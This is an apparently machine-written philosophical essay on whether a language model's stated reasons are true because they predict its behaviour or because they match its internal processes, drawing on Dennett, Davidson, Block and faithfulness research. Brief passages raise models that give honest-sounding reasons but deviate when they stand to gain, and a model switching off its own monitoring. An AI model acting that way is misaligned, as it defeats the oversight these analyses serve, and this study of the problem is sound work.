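# Instrumentalist and realist readings of a language model's stated reasons

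## What a stated reason is and what could make it true

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. People who use the chatbots, coding assistants and software agents that run on these models often want to know why they got a particular output. When asked, a model will produce a sentence that has the form of a reason. Many recent models also write out their working before they answer, and that working contains reasons too. A *stated reason* is a model's account, in words, of why it gave an output or took an action.

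What would make such a statement true is disputed. On an *instrumentalist reading*, a stated reason is true, or true enough, if it lets people predict what the model does. This view is related to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which ascribes beliefs and aims to a system because doing so predicts its behaviour. On a *realist reading*, a stated reason is true only if it matches the process inside the model that produced the output.

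Suppose a software team uses a language model to review code. The model reads each change before it goes into the shared program, and accepts or rejects it. It rejects one change and writes "because it has no tests". Tests are short programs that run the new code and check its results, and many teams insist on them, so the reason is an ordinary one. Whether it is true depends on whether one takes the instrumentalist or the realist reading.

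Safety work relies on models' stated reasons. Monitors read models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, and investigators ask models to explain what they did. If a stated reason can predict behaviour well and still be wrong about the process that produced it, people who rely on it have to know whether they need a good prediction or a correct account of that process.

### Text before the answer and text after it

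A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The network takes in the user's request and whatever the model has already written, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer turns one set of numbers, the model's activations, into another. The network then outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the network again. Producing a verdict such as "reject" may take only a run or two, while a page of working takes hundreds.

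Within a run, results move only from lower layers to higher ones. Later runs can use activations from earlier runs, but each layer can use only those from layers below it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that in the transformer, the design behind nearly all frontier models, a late layer's result can get back to an early layer only through written text. The model produces each token from the top layer's output and takes it in at the bottom layer on the next run.

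A *reasoning trace*, also called a chain of thought, is the text a model writes before its answer. Suppose the review model lists the changed files, notes that none of them is a test, and then gives its verdict. The runs that produce the verdict have that note as part of their input. Korbak and colleagues describe the trace as working memory and argue that any sufficiently long series of reasoning steps must pass through it at some point. The trace works as memory only because it is text like any other. Amii's *Unreliable narrators* (2026), an explainer from a Canadian AI institute, describes how researchers can alter a model's trace and restart the model from there without the model being able to distinguish the altered text from its own.

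An *after-the-fact explanation* is a stated reason that comes after the answer, for instance in reply to "why?". It cannot have caused the answer and instead depends on it. When a model gives its reason for a rejection, for example, the rejection is already in the text it is working from. *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) tests models in both orders, using the older names "explain-then-predict" for a trace followed by an answer and "predict-then-explain" for an answer followed by an explanation.

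A stated reason can be true or false whether it appears in a trace before the answer or in a later explanation. A person who says on Tuesday why she sold her car on Monday may be right, and a model explaining its verdict can still look up activations from the runs that produced it. A model can also compute its answer before it writes the trace that seems to lead there. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations, on five small open models at the last token before the trace began. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes mostly scored above 0.9 at predicting the eventual answer. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a reasoning model's choice to call a software tool, in some cases before the model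 had written any reasoning.

This is not true of every task. The probes of Cox and colleagues did much worse on logical deduction, where writing out the steps helped the models most. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), a probe at the end of the prompt did no better than chance on a synthetic puzzle, though this does not prove that the model needed its written rationale. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that can abstain from acting, the decision was no easier to read from activations than from the text alone until the end of the trace, where the score jumped to 0.976. That jump may only reflect information carried over from the words just written. So a trace may have shaped the answer that follows it, but this has to be checked case by case.

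### Sounding right, predicting, describing

One can ask whether the reason "because it has no tests" sounds right, whether it predicts what the model does, and whether it describes what produced the rejection. People often confuse these three questions, which can have different answers.

A stated reason is *plausible* if it sounds right to the reader. When an experienced programmer finds a reason convincing, her agreement reflects her own judgment and the habits of her trade. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separated plausibility from *faithfulness*, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the process behind the output. Their simplest case is a text generator that learns from explanations written by people. It will produce convincing explanations because it learned from convincing ones, but nothing in the set-up ties them to the decisions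 they accompany. They conclude that tests of faithfulness should not use human ratings, because a person who could judge whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, add that plausibility varies with the reader. A layman may be convinced by a diagnosis full of technical terms when a doctor would see the flaw in it.

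A model's stated reason can sound plausible and still be a poor guide to what the model will do. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car kills four men if it continues straight and four women if it swerves. The model chose to go straight and explained that, with equal numbers on both sides, it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. Moral philosophers have defended versions of this principle. But when the researchers swapped the genders, the model swerved, although under its stated principle it should have gone straight again.

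A stated reason can also predict a model's answers well while misdescribing how the model reached them. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues) discusses an experiment in which researchers traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model used something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size, alongside features that do the calculation. When asked how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. That description is plausible but wrong. Somebody who believed it would still forecast the model's answers to other small sums well, since both procedures arrive at the same totals.

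The word "faithful" has different meanings in this literature. Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation faithful if it is true to the process behind the model's answer. Mayne and colleagues call it faithful if reading it helps someone predict the model's answers to similar questions. Barez and colleagues ask for more than either, and want the reasoning to be sound as well as accurately reported. Two papers can therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether explanations are faithful without disagreeing about any fact.

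The instrumentalist and the realist agree that a stated reason's plausibility doesn't show that it is true, but they disagree about what makes it true. For the instrumentalist, "because it has no tests" is true if people who rely on it can predict the model's verdicts. They would expect the model to accept the change if the programmer adds tests and resubmits, and to reject a change that would have passed if someone removes its tests. The instrumentalist must still say how often such predictions have to be right, and over what range of changes. For the realist, the sentence is true if, on this occasion, the model's processing registered that tests were missing and this caused the rejection.

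The instrumentalist's claim is about a pattern across many reviews, while the realist's is about a single event. A realist can accept the stated reason for Monday's rejection even if the model approves a change with no tests on Wednesday. As long as the pattern holds, an instrumentalist can accept that reason even if Monday's rejection had an unusual cause.

A realist can accept a stated reason that leaves out much of the computation, as long as it includes whatever most influenced the output. A five-word sentence like "Because it has no tests" cannot reproduce billions of multiplications, and Barez and colleagues do not ask for a one-to-one match between the words and the computation. Jacovi and Goldberg go further and call strict faithfulness a "unicorn", because every explanation is an approximation and loses information. They ask for a degree of faithfulness instead.

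### Justifications, motives and causes

Philosophers of action distinguish different uses of "because". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a *justifying reason*, because it counts in favour of the tax whatever her motive. If she introduces the tax because of that fact, it is also her *motivating reason*. But a corrupt minister might introduce the same tax because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks. The reduction in obesity would still justify the tax just as well, but it would have played no part in her decision.

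Othello shows the reverse. He kills Desdemona because, as he thinks, she has been unfaithful. The consideration that moves him is false, so it does not justify the killing.

Both cases have a counterpart in code review. Suppose the change has no tests, but the model rejected it because of who wrote it. The missing tests would justify the rejection, but the stated reason is false as an account of what the model acted on. Now suppose the tests exist, in a folder the model overlooked. The rejection is a mistake, but "because it has no tests" may accurately explain how the model made it. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that a model can faithfully explain a wrong answer, and that a convincing explanation can misstate what influenced the model. A programmer who opens the change and sees no tests has therefore confirmed that the rejection was justified, but not that the missing tests were the model's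 reason for it.

Some causes of a model's output are not reasons at all. Language models are sensitive to spacing, capital letters and punctuation, and Herrewijnen and colleagues remark that removing a comma from the input can change the output. If a stray comma changed the review model's verdict from "accept" to "reject", the comma belongs in a full causal history of the rejection. But it is a *mere cause*, because it does not count for or against the change and the model did not reject the change in light of it. A realist should want to know about the comma, because it affects how far to trust the stated reason, but should not suppose that every cause belongs in a statement of reasons.

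It is unclear whether a language model can have a motivating reason in the full human sense. On most of the accounts that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys, someone who acts for a reason must at least believe the consideration, and many philosophers add that she must see it as favouring the action. People disagree about whether models believe anything. The realist reading needs only an internal state that carries the information that tests are missing and leads to the verdict in roughly the way the stated reason implies. Such a state would count as a motivating reason here even if it involves no conscious experience.

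### What makes it true and how anyone could tell

A doctor who holds that influenza is a viral infection may still diagnose it from a fever and a cough. In the same way, a realist about stated reasons can use predictive tests without taking the results to be what makes a reason true. Suppose a model says it rejected a code change because the change lacked tests, and the realist adds tests and submits it again. If the model still rejects the change, that counts against the stated reason on either reading. If the model accepts it, an instrumentalist has observed part of what makes the reason true, while the realist has only evidence that it is true. An instrumentalist may also look inside the model, because knowing the mechanism can help to forecast cases that nobody has tried.

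The realist relies on indirect evidence because a model's reasoning process is hard to observe. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) attributes this difficulty to the lack of any ground-truth explanation to compare with, made worse by models that have billions of parameters and are often proprietary. Researchers therefore change a model's inputs and observe its outputs. To draw conclusions about the reasoning process from these observations, they need assumptions, which Jacovi and Goldberg set out. Their "prediction assumption" holds that on similar inputs a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. Their "model assumption" holds that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process.

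The addition example is evidence against the model assumption, because carrying the one and consulting a lookup table are different processes with the same output. If the assumption always held, a reason that got all the behaviour right would also have to get the process right, and there would be little point in distinguishing the two readings. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that both assumptions break down for language models, since the same prompt can yield different answers on different runs and a trivial edit can flip a decision. This makes the behavioural clues weaker but still of some use. Jacovi and Goldberg note that the prediction assumption is better for disproving faithfulness than for proving it, since one bad case may be enough to disprove it, while proving it would take a very large number of good ones.

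A model might also get its own reason right by luck. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that accurately describes itself as "a transformer-based language model". The model may say this only because it was trained to, without inspecting anything. The report is then "ungrounded", meaning that the state it describes did not cause it. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) likewise counts a self-report as introspection only if it is causally connected to the state it describes.

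"Because it has no tests" could easily be true by luck in this way. Reviewers often write that sentence or one like it, and a model that has learned from their reviews might attach it to almost any rejection. If the missing tests did cause this rejection, the sentence is true on the realist reading. But the model would have written it anyway, so the sentence is no evidence of what happened inside the model.

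## The instrumentalist reading: reasons as tools of prediction

A programmer who sends her work to the review model every day may care only about what it will accept. If "because it has no tests" lets her predict its verdicts, she can use that reason without knowing anything about the network. People explain one another in much the same way, saying that a colleague left early because she wanted to beat the traffic without examining her brain. Dennett (1991) holds in *Real Patterns* that without this power to predict each other from beliefs and desires, people could have no shared projects or relationships.

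### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett distinguishes three *stances*, or strategies for predicting what a thing will do. From the *physical stance*, we work from its material make-up and the laws of physics. From the *design stance*, we ignore the material and consider how the parts are meant to function. From the *intentional stance*, we treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly.

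His favourite example is a chess-playing computer, which Zerilli retells in *Explaining machine learning decisions* (2020). From the physical stance, one would calculate the flow of electrons that follows each key press. From the design stance, one would work through the millions of lines of code that the processor is about to run. Either method could give an accurate forecast but would take enormous time and effort. From the intentional stance, one assumes that the computer knows the rules and the position and wants to win, then ranks the 20 or 30 legal moves from wisest to most foolish and bets on one of the top four. This prediction will sometimes be wrong, but making it requires only a knowledge of chess.

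The same assumptions can explain a move once the computer has made it. Saying "It moved the knight because that was the best move available" attributes a belief and a goal to the computer, and anyone who knows chess can judge whether the reason was a good one.

In the chess example the observer supplies the reason, but a language model states its own. Its sentence "because it has no tests" is one more output of the system that the observer is trying to predict. An instrumentalist need not give that sentence special authority, and can treat it as one proposed interpretation of the model to be weighed against other people's, such as "it rejects anything from new staff". A model can therefore be wrong about its own reasons on the instrumentalist reading too. GPT-5.2 was wrong in this way about the car dilemma, when it cited a principle that did not predict its choice once the genders were swapped.

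### Useful fictions and real patterns

For a *strict instrumentalist*, "the computer wants to win" is a useful fiction, and calling it true only means that it is worth using. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett claims more than this, though readers have often taken him to be a strict instrumentalist. He compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which are mathematical points rather than pieces of matter. Anyone can define equally abstract points that are of no use, such as his example of the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he has ever lost. Centres of gravity have a better claim to be real than such points because they help to represent real forces. Beliefs, he argues, have a similar claim because they pick out real patterns in behaviour.

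Dennett bases his test for whether a pattern is real on the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness. A series is random if no description of it is shorter than a list of every item. Dennett prints several frames of 900 dots, all from a program that alternates ten black dots with ten white ones and adds varying amounts of noise. Listing a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. When there is little noise, "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for these dots" takes far fewer. By this test, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, even if nobody ever finds that description.

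The same test applies to a stated reason. Suppose the review model has given 1,000 verdicts, half of them rejections, on changes that an observer can inspect. Recording the verdicts one by one takes 1,000 bits. If the rule "reject whatever has no tests" gets 900 of them right, the observer needs only the rule and a record of the 100 exceptions, which takes about 470 bits in the most compact coding. If the rule gets only 500 right, recording the exceptions takes as many bits as recording the verdicts, so the stated reason has identified no pattern.

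Dennett sets no threshold for how accurate a description must be. He imagines two people betting on the next dot, one using a simple rule with many errors and the other a complicated rule with few, and says both can get rich. Which rule is better depends on how much effort each takes and how dangerous the errors are. He contrasts this with astrology, remarking that nobody has ever got rich by betting on its patterns.

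Some patterns are invisible without the right concepts. Dennett illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each tick, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns on, and every other cell turns off. Mathematicians have shown that a large enough arrangement of cells can work as a general-purpose computer, so some arrangement, perhaps of ten trillion cells, could play chess. Someone who applied the rule cell by cell could predict the grid perfectly and never notice the game, while an observer who recognised the chess player could predict much of what came next by thinking about chess.

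A real pattern in behaviour need not have a matching structure inside the system. The philosopher Jerry Fodor disagreed, holding that beliefs are real only if they also exist as structures in the brain. In reply, Dennett shows that two very different processes can produce nearly the same black bars. One prints sharp bars and adds noise. The other scatters dots around five positions, then repeatedly changes small groups of dots to their majority colour, which creates sharp edges as a by-product. Even someone who knows which process was used can reasonably describe the result as bars.

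Dennett suspects that something like the voting process underlies human beliefs. The underlying activity is complicated, and putting it into words makes it look more definite than it is, because words are discrete. The same could be true of a model's stated reasons. "Because it has no tests" may be a neat summary of a verdict that the missing tests, the length of the change and its style each influenced a little.

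In Dennett's view, beliefs can still be causes. He argues that to find a predictive pattern is to find a causal power. A sign reading "Free Lunch" draws a bigger crowd where more people can read it, and changing its meaning affects the crowd more than changing its lettering. By that standard, adding tests to a rejected change and resubmitting it is already a causal experiment. A realist may also want a cause inside the model. *Mild realism, causation, and folk psychology* (1995) describes how Dennett's position conflicts with the view that beliefs are internal states that cause actions, and argues that there is not enough reason to accept that view. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) finds it unclear how realist Dennett's account is and proposes a stricter criterion, under which a system has a pattern to the extent that a short program can faithfully interpret the system's physical states as having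 that pattern. This would exclude patterns that only a long and contrived interpretation could find.

*Interpretationism*, a related view, holds that a system's beliefs and reasons are whatever the best overall interpretation of its behaviour assigns to it. The interpretation has to make the system's beliefs, aims and actions fit together as those of a rational agent, so a rule that fits one set of verdicts is not enough. Dennett and Donald Davidson both accept versions of this view, but Dennett thinks that two equally good interpretations may disagree about important cases. In his example, Brown and Jones both predict Ella's behaviour well over the years, but only Brown predicts that she will kill herself. Even if she does, Jones may treat his failure as noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about her dinner order. Dennett holds that there may be no deeper fact that settles which of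 them described her real beliefs.

That possibility matters for safety work, where the disputed case may be the only one of interest. Two accounts of a model's reasons might agree on every routine request but disagree about what the model would do if it could switch off its own monitoring, and an investigator can't dismiss that case as noise.

Dennett ends by declining to call his view either instrumentalism or realism. But he, strict instrumentalists and interpretationists would all judge the stated reason "because it has no tests" by how well it fits the model's behaviour.

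### The argument from human decisions

Courts, banks and public agencies use machine learning to help decide who gets parole, a loan or a benefit. Critics have demanded explanations of how these systems work inside. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect a double standard, since people's decisions are often opaque too. Zerilli's later paper develops the case for judging machine decisions by explanations of the ordinary human kind. The argument runs roughly as follows:

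1. When a machine takes over a decision from a person, its explanations should by default meet the same standard as the person's.
2. People justify their decisions by citing beliefs and desires.
3. Nobody expects those explanations to describe the neural processes behind the decision.
4. So an explanation of a machine's decision is often good enough for judging whether the decision was justified, provided that it has a similar belief-desire form and tracks the machine's behaviour.

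Zerilli supports the default in the opening premise by pointing out that brains and deep networks are both too complex for anyone to follow step by step. He imagines a town council that bans tall buildings. Scanning each councillor's brain before the vote would be less informative than a statement that the council thought the ban necessary to protect local recreational facilities. The 2019 paper adds evidence that people's reasons are often rationalisations. A judge, for example, may decide on a fair outcome and only then look for a precedent to support it.

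Zerilli also argues for the conclusion without the comparison to people. The person affected by a decision can understand a short explanation in terms of beliefs and goals, and prediction can be used to check that explanation. To judge whether the decision was justified, one has to know that the factors cited were really at work. He takes this to mean that one could reliably predict the same outcome from them if events were replayed. The predictions should be significantly better than chance and no worse than those based on people's own reasons. Prediction alone is not enough, because someone could simulate a system perfectly and still not understand why it behaved as it did.

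Zerilli gives the example of an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. The explanation "It took snow as a sign of a wolf" describes the classifier's behaviour and shows that its classification was unjustified. A justifying explanation, in his sense, only has to let someone assess the decision. It may be highly idealised, and he takes no side on whether the beliefs it mentions are inner structures, patterns or convenient fictions. His criterion is whether ascribing them makes the system easier to predict.

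The weakest step is from "these factors were at work" to "these factors predict the outcome". Zerilli discusses a model that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending from their age and criminal history, which both correlate with race, though race is not an input. An explanation that cited race might predict the scores well, and he says it would be valuable but "in some measure misleading". If being at work only meant being predictive, the explanation could not mislead in this way. Even someone who only wants to judge a decision may therefore need to know which of two correlated factors produced it.

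Others object to holding machines and people to the same standard. In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill is willing to grant that AI is as transparent as people are, but he argues that people's hidden processes are fairly stable, similar from person to person and safe, whereas those of AI systems vary widely and change fast. An AI system could give reasons as good as any person's while its hidden processes found new ways to discriminate, and the plausible reasons would help to conceal them. Hill also appeals to the fear that an AI might destroy humanity in pursuit of some trivial goal, but he admits that one may doubt this, and his argument doesn't depend on it. When a colleague says she rejected a change for lack of tests, her listener knows enough about how people behave to fill in what she left out. He knows far less about a new model, so its stated reason needs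 testing over a wider range of cases before he relies on it.

Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a higher standard for algorithms in certain situations. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* argues that reasons can regulate the behaviour of those who give them. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, go further than Zerilli in the other direction, arguing that fairness, trust and the ability to contest a decision depend less on transparency than on whether an algorithm can help people understand why its decision is correct. Such an explanation gives a justifying reason, which need not be what led the algorithm to its decision.

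### Where the argument stops

Zerilli confines his argument to explanations that purport to justify decisions. He sets aside their use in controlling and improving systems, which he describes as secondary aims of the research he is defending. He also lists cases in which judging a decision requires a deeper, design-level account, most obviously when an explanation fails to predict reliably. He suggests that very simple systems may also require a fuller account, since what they do hardly resembles deciding.

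People may also know a system's reason but not how to interpret it. One system predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were more likely to recover, probably because doctors treated them more aggressively. A doctor who knew only that the system rated asthma patients as low-risk could predict its ratings but not tell whether to act on them. Finally, Zerilli says that fixing a malfunction may require understanding the system in depth, and that people seek design-level explanations to control systems, improve their performance and understand them generally.

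A rejected loan applicant wants to know whether the bank had good grounds. Someone auditing a model wants to know what it will do in new situations, and an engineer repairing it wants to know what to change. Much safety work is auditing or repair of this kind. Zerilli does not show, or claim to show, that a predictive explanation is enough for the auditor or the engineer, but he also does not show that it is useless to them.

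Zerilli's argument also assumes that the system has no motive to deceive. He has classifiers in mind, which he considers too unsophisticated to have such motives. He contrasts them with a corrupt parole officer who has a secret connection to a prisoner and stands to gain from his release. The officer's decisions will remain obscure, Zerilli says, until his true motives come out. Zerilli can dismiss that worry for classifiers, but a language model writes its own reasons and can write false ones, so its good faith needs evidence. If a model gave honest-sounding reasons in every ordinary case and departed from them only when it stood to gain something, a high average score for prediction would hide the departures.

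### Whether models have reasons at all

Zerilli attributes beliefs and goals to a network only by analogy. In *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, Graff (2025) rejects the idea that explanations of black-box models reveal the models' reasons. He considers two families of philosophical accounts of reasons and argues that neither fits.

Causal and dispositional accounts identify a person's reasons with states that lead her to act. These states must include a normative attitude, in which she takes something to count in favour of what she does. Graff finds it unclear how the states of a black-box model could ground such an attitude. Interpretative accounts hold that a reason shows a decision in a positive light from the decision-maker's perspective. Anyone who offers such a reason must be able to answer accurately when asked why the consideration mattered, and must assume that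 the decision-maker has recognisable concerns and beliefs. A tool that highlights the snow in a photograph cannot explain why snow should matter to the classifier. Graff concludes that such tools are better understood as giving causal explanations, and warns that talk of reasons may create false expectations and lead users to rely too much on the tools.

Graff's argument is about classification models and the methods people use to explain them. Unlike those models, language models can answer follow-up questions. If asked why missing tests matter, the review model may say that untested code could break something later. This meets part of the interpretative demand, but the answer also has to be accurate. One check is whether the same concern shows up in the model's other behaviour. If the model also writes tests for its own code and objects to other risky changes, that is some evidence of a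 recognisable concern. If it does neither, its answer was probably a stock phrase.

On the causal accounts, Graff's objection applies to language models with little change. A model can write fluently about what counts in favour of what without any internal state that amounts to treating something as a reason. An instrumentalist can accept this, because she makes no claim about such states. Zerilli could accept it too, since he allows that an explanation without beliefs and desires would serve just as well if it were short and predictive. Graff's warning about over-reliance is harder to set aside, because a language model writes "I rejected it because", as a person would, whereas a highlighted photograph looks like the output of a tool.

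### A machine that looks everything up

Perfect prediction may still leave something out. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that can hold a sensible typed conversation for an hour. A person can type only so much in that time, so the number of possible conversations is enormous but finite. Programmers store every conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After the person replies, it looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

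The machine will answer sensibly whatever anyone types, but Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that all the intelligence it displays belongs to its programmers. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a doctrine he calls *psychologism*. He holds that some kinds of processing, such as looking up every reply, rule intelligence out, but he would call Martians intelligent even if their minds worked quite differently from ours.

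A code reviewer could work in the same way. Programmers store a verdict and a reason for every possible change up to some length, and they reject exactly those changes that lack tests. The reason "because it has no tests" then predicts every rejection, including those of changes nobody will ever submit. A strict instrumentalist would accept the reason. It also passes Dennett's compression test, since a short rule describes all the verdicts even though the machine stores them one at a time. But no part of the machine registers that tests are missing. The programmers did that when they filled in the table, and the machine only matches a string of text and prints the entry beside it.

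Block answers several objections. One is that, by his reasoning, any machine's intelligence would belong to its programmers. He replies that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems could produce answers of its own, whereas his machine only prints lines that someone has already thought of. Another objection is that he is redefining "intelligent". In reply, he describes a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Onlookers may think he is a genius until they learn his method. Block argues that the ordinary idea of intelligence therefore already allows that performance can mislead.

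*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour, not to its internal processing. The machine resembles a suitor reciting love poetry someone else is whispering to him. If this is right, one can deny the machine intelligence without adopting psychologism. However, the reply doesn't change the status of the code reviewer's stated reason, because that reason still predicts every verdict.

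Block needs such a machine to be possible only in principle, even if nobody could build one. He acknowledges that readers may find this a strange sense of "possible". Language models can't rely entirely on stored answers, since they handle far more possible prompts than they could store answers to. They may still look up some results, as Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to have done for part of its addition.

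An instrumentalist can grant Block's point about intelligence and say that it does not affect stated reasons. A programmer who wants to know which changes will pass loses nothing if the reviewer is a giant table, as long as the reason predicts every entry. With an actual model, nobody can check every case. People test a sample and guess at the rest, and two mechanisms that agree on the sample may differ elsewhere. "Because it has no tests" would predict the old verdicts of a table and a network equally well, but the mechanism would still matter to a team that wants to alter the reviewer so that it accepts untested changes to documentation. The team would have to find and rewrite every relevant entry in a table, while a single change might be enough in a network that registers missing tests in one place.

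## The realist reading: reasons as causes

A team that wants its reviewer to stop rejecting certain changes has to find out what causes the rejections. Realists think that a reason given with "because" is already a causal claim, even when nobody plans to alter the system. Their best-known argument for this is about people.

### Having a reason and acting on it

In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events*, 2001), Davidson asks how a reason explains an action. He holds that someone who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and believes that her action is of that kind. For example, a man who flips a switch wants to light the room and believes that flipping the switch will do it. But a person can have such an attitude and belief and perform the action without doing so because of them.

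Davidson discusses a driver who raises his arm as he approaches a turn. The driver knows that he ought to signal and that he can do so by raising his arm. That gives him a reason to raise it, but he may have raised it for a different reason, such as waving to a friend. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, people have many reasons for acting as they did, but only one is the reason they acted on. Davidson concludes that this reason is the one that caused the action. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, many philosophers of the time were convinced that reasons could not be causes, and Davidson's paper did the most to make the causal view dominant.

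A model that reviews code could have two sufficient reasons to reject a change and act on only one of them. Suppose it rejects every change without tests and every change longer than 1,000 lines, and it receives a change that is both untested and too long. Either rule predicts the rejection. The model would still reject the change if someone only added tests or only shortened it, so these results don't show which fact produced the original verdict. There may still be a clear answer inside the model, where the length may have determined the verdict before the lack of tests could affect it. An instrumentalist can reply that both rules are worth knowing and that nothing useful is left to find out. A realist thinks that if the length alone produced the verdict, "because it has no tests" is false, however well it predicts what the model does.

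A reason can also be a cause without being much use for prediction. Gilbert Ryle analysed "he boasted from vanity" as a claim about what the man does whenever he has the chance to win admiration. Davidson mentions the usual objection that a man may boast from vanity only once. He accepts that no strict law connects reasons to the actions they explain, but argues that reasons can still be causes.

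Some of Davidson's opponents, inspired by Wittgenstein, held that a reason explains an action by fitting it into a familiar pattern of beliefs, goals and social rules. Davidson agrees that reasons do this, but the pattern contains both the reason and the action, so pointing to it does not show how the reason explains the action. One could reply the same way to someone who relies on Dennett's real patterns, although Dennett would answer that a predictive pattern is already a causal power.

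Davidson's argument is not conclusive. *Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* points out that causalists must appeal to the strength of competing motives to explain why someone acts on one reason rather than another, and that their opponents can use the same idea. For a model, one might measure the strength of two considerations by how often each wins when they conflict. But this would describe a pattern across many cases, and would not show which one led to the answer in a case where both favored it.

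### The wrong kind of cause

Causation is not enough either. Davidson borrows an example from Daniel Bennett in which a man shoots at someone he wants to kill and misses. The noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The man's desire caused the death, but it is doubtful that he killed the victim intentionally. Philosophers call such a sequence a *deviant causal chain*.

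David Armstrong suggested that the events must roughly follow the agent's own reasoning, in which the trigger fires the gun and the bullet hits the victim. Davidson is unsure whether this can be made to work, and he thinks a related problem has no solution. In his example, a climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement they would have justified, but he never chose to let go. Davidson says that attitudes must cause an action "in the right way", and that he despairs of spelling out what that way is.

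Models could have deviant chains of both kinds. Tests add lines to a change, so a change without them tends to be short. If the review model rejects short changes, the absence of tests may have caused the rejection by making the change short. Adding tests would reverse the verdict, as the stated reason implies, but the model would be responding to length. In a version of the climber's case, the model might detect that tests are missing, which causes it to start imitating hostile reviews and reject whatever it reads. Missing tests would again be a cause of the rejection, but the model would not have treated them as a ground for it.

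For the realist, a stated reason must identify a cause of the output and be roughly right about how that cause led to it. Philosophers can usually only imagine how this happens in people, but researchers who can read and change a model's activations can propose an explanation and check it.

### People who misreport causes

If "because" makes a causal claim, people get such claims wrong too. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. When the researchers asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position. When the researchers asked directly whether position might have mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

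In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words. Some pairs were meant to prompt a particular answer to a later question. For example, "ocean" and "moon" were meant to prompt "Tide" when the students had to name a detergent. Across eight such prompts, the share of students giving the expected answer rose from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could remember nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave one as a reason for their answer. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

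Nisbett and Wilson think that people often explain themselves by consulting a theory of what usually causes what, instead of observing their own thinking. They tested something close to this by having students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the emotional impact that students reported, but 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted nearly the same effect, so the readers' accounts of their own reactions were no better than outsiders' guesses. On this theory, people are sometimes right about their reasons, but only because the usual cause happens to be the real one. Similarly, a model that writes "because it has no tests" after almost any rejection would be right only when the lack of tests happened to be the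 real cause.

These experiments measure effects on groups, so they do not show that any particular person was wrong. If position had made no difference, about 13 of the 52 shoppers would still have chosen the pair on the right. Position might also have made a pair feel finer to a shopper, who then chose it because it felt finer. She would then have reported a real cause and omitted an earlier one. Nisbett and Wilson say they deliberately looked for situations in which people would be mistaken. They add that they chose badly, since most of the influences they expected to matter did not, and their own predictions were no more accurate than their subjects' reports.

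Later work has questioned the stockings result itself. *The Role of the Position Effect in Theory and Simulation* (2006) reports that the preference for the right appears only in one spatial arrangement, and that people can predict it correctly with enough help imagining the situation. Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani, in *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*, found a preference for the right in a Japanese cafeteria and in supermarkets, but cite an American study in which shoppers favoured the middle of the shelf. They suspect the cause is often which hand people use. In an earlier experiment, a blood-pressure cuff on one arm led participants to pick items with the other. Those using their right hand took 62% of their items from the rightmost row, and those using their left took 63% from the leftmost.

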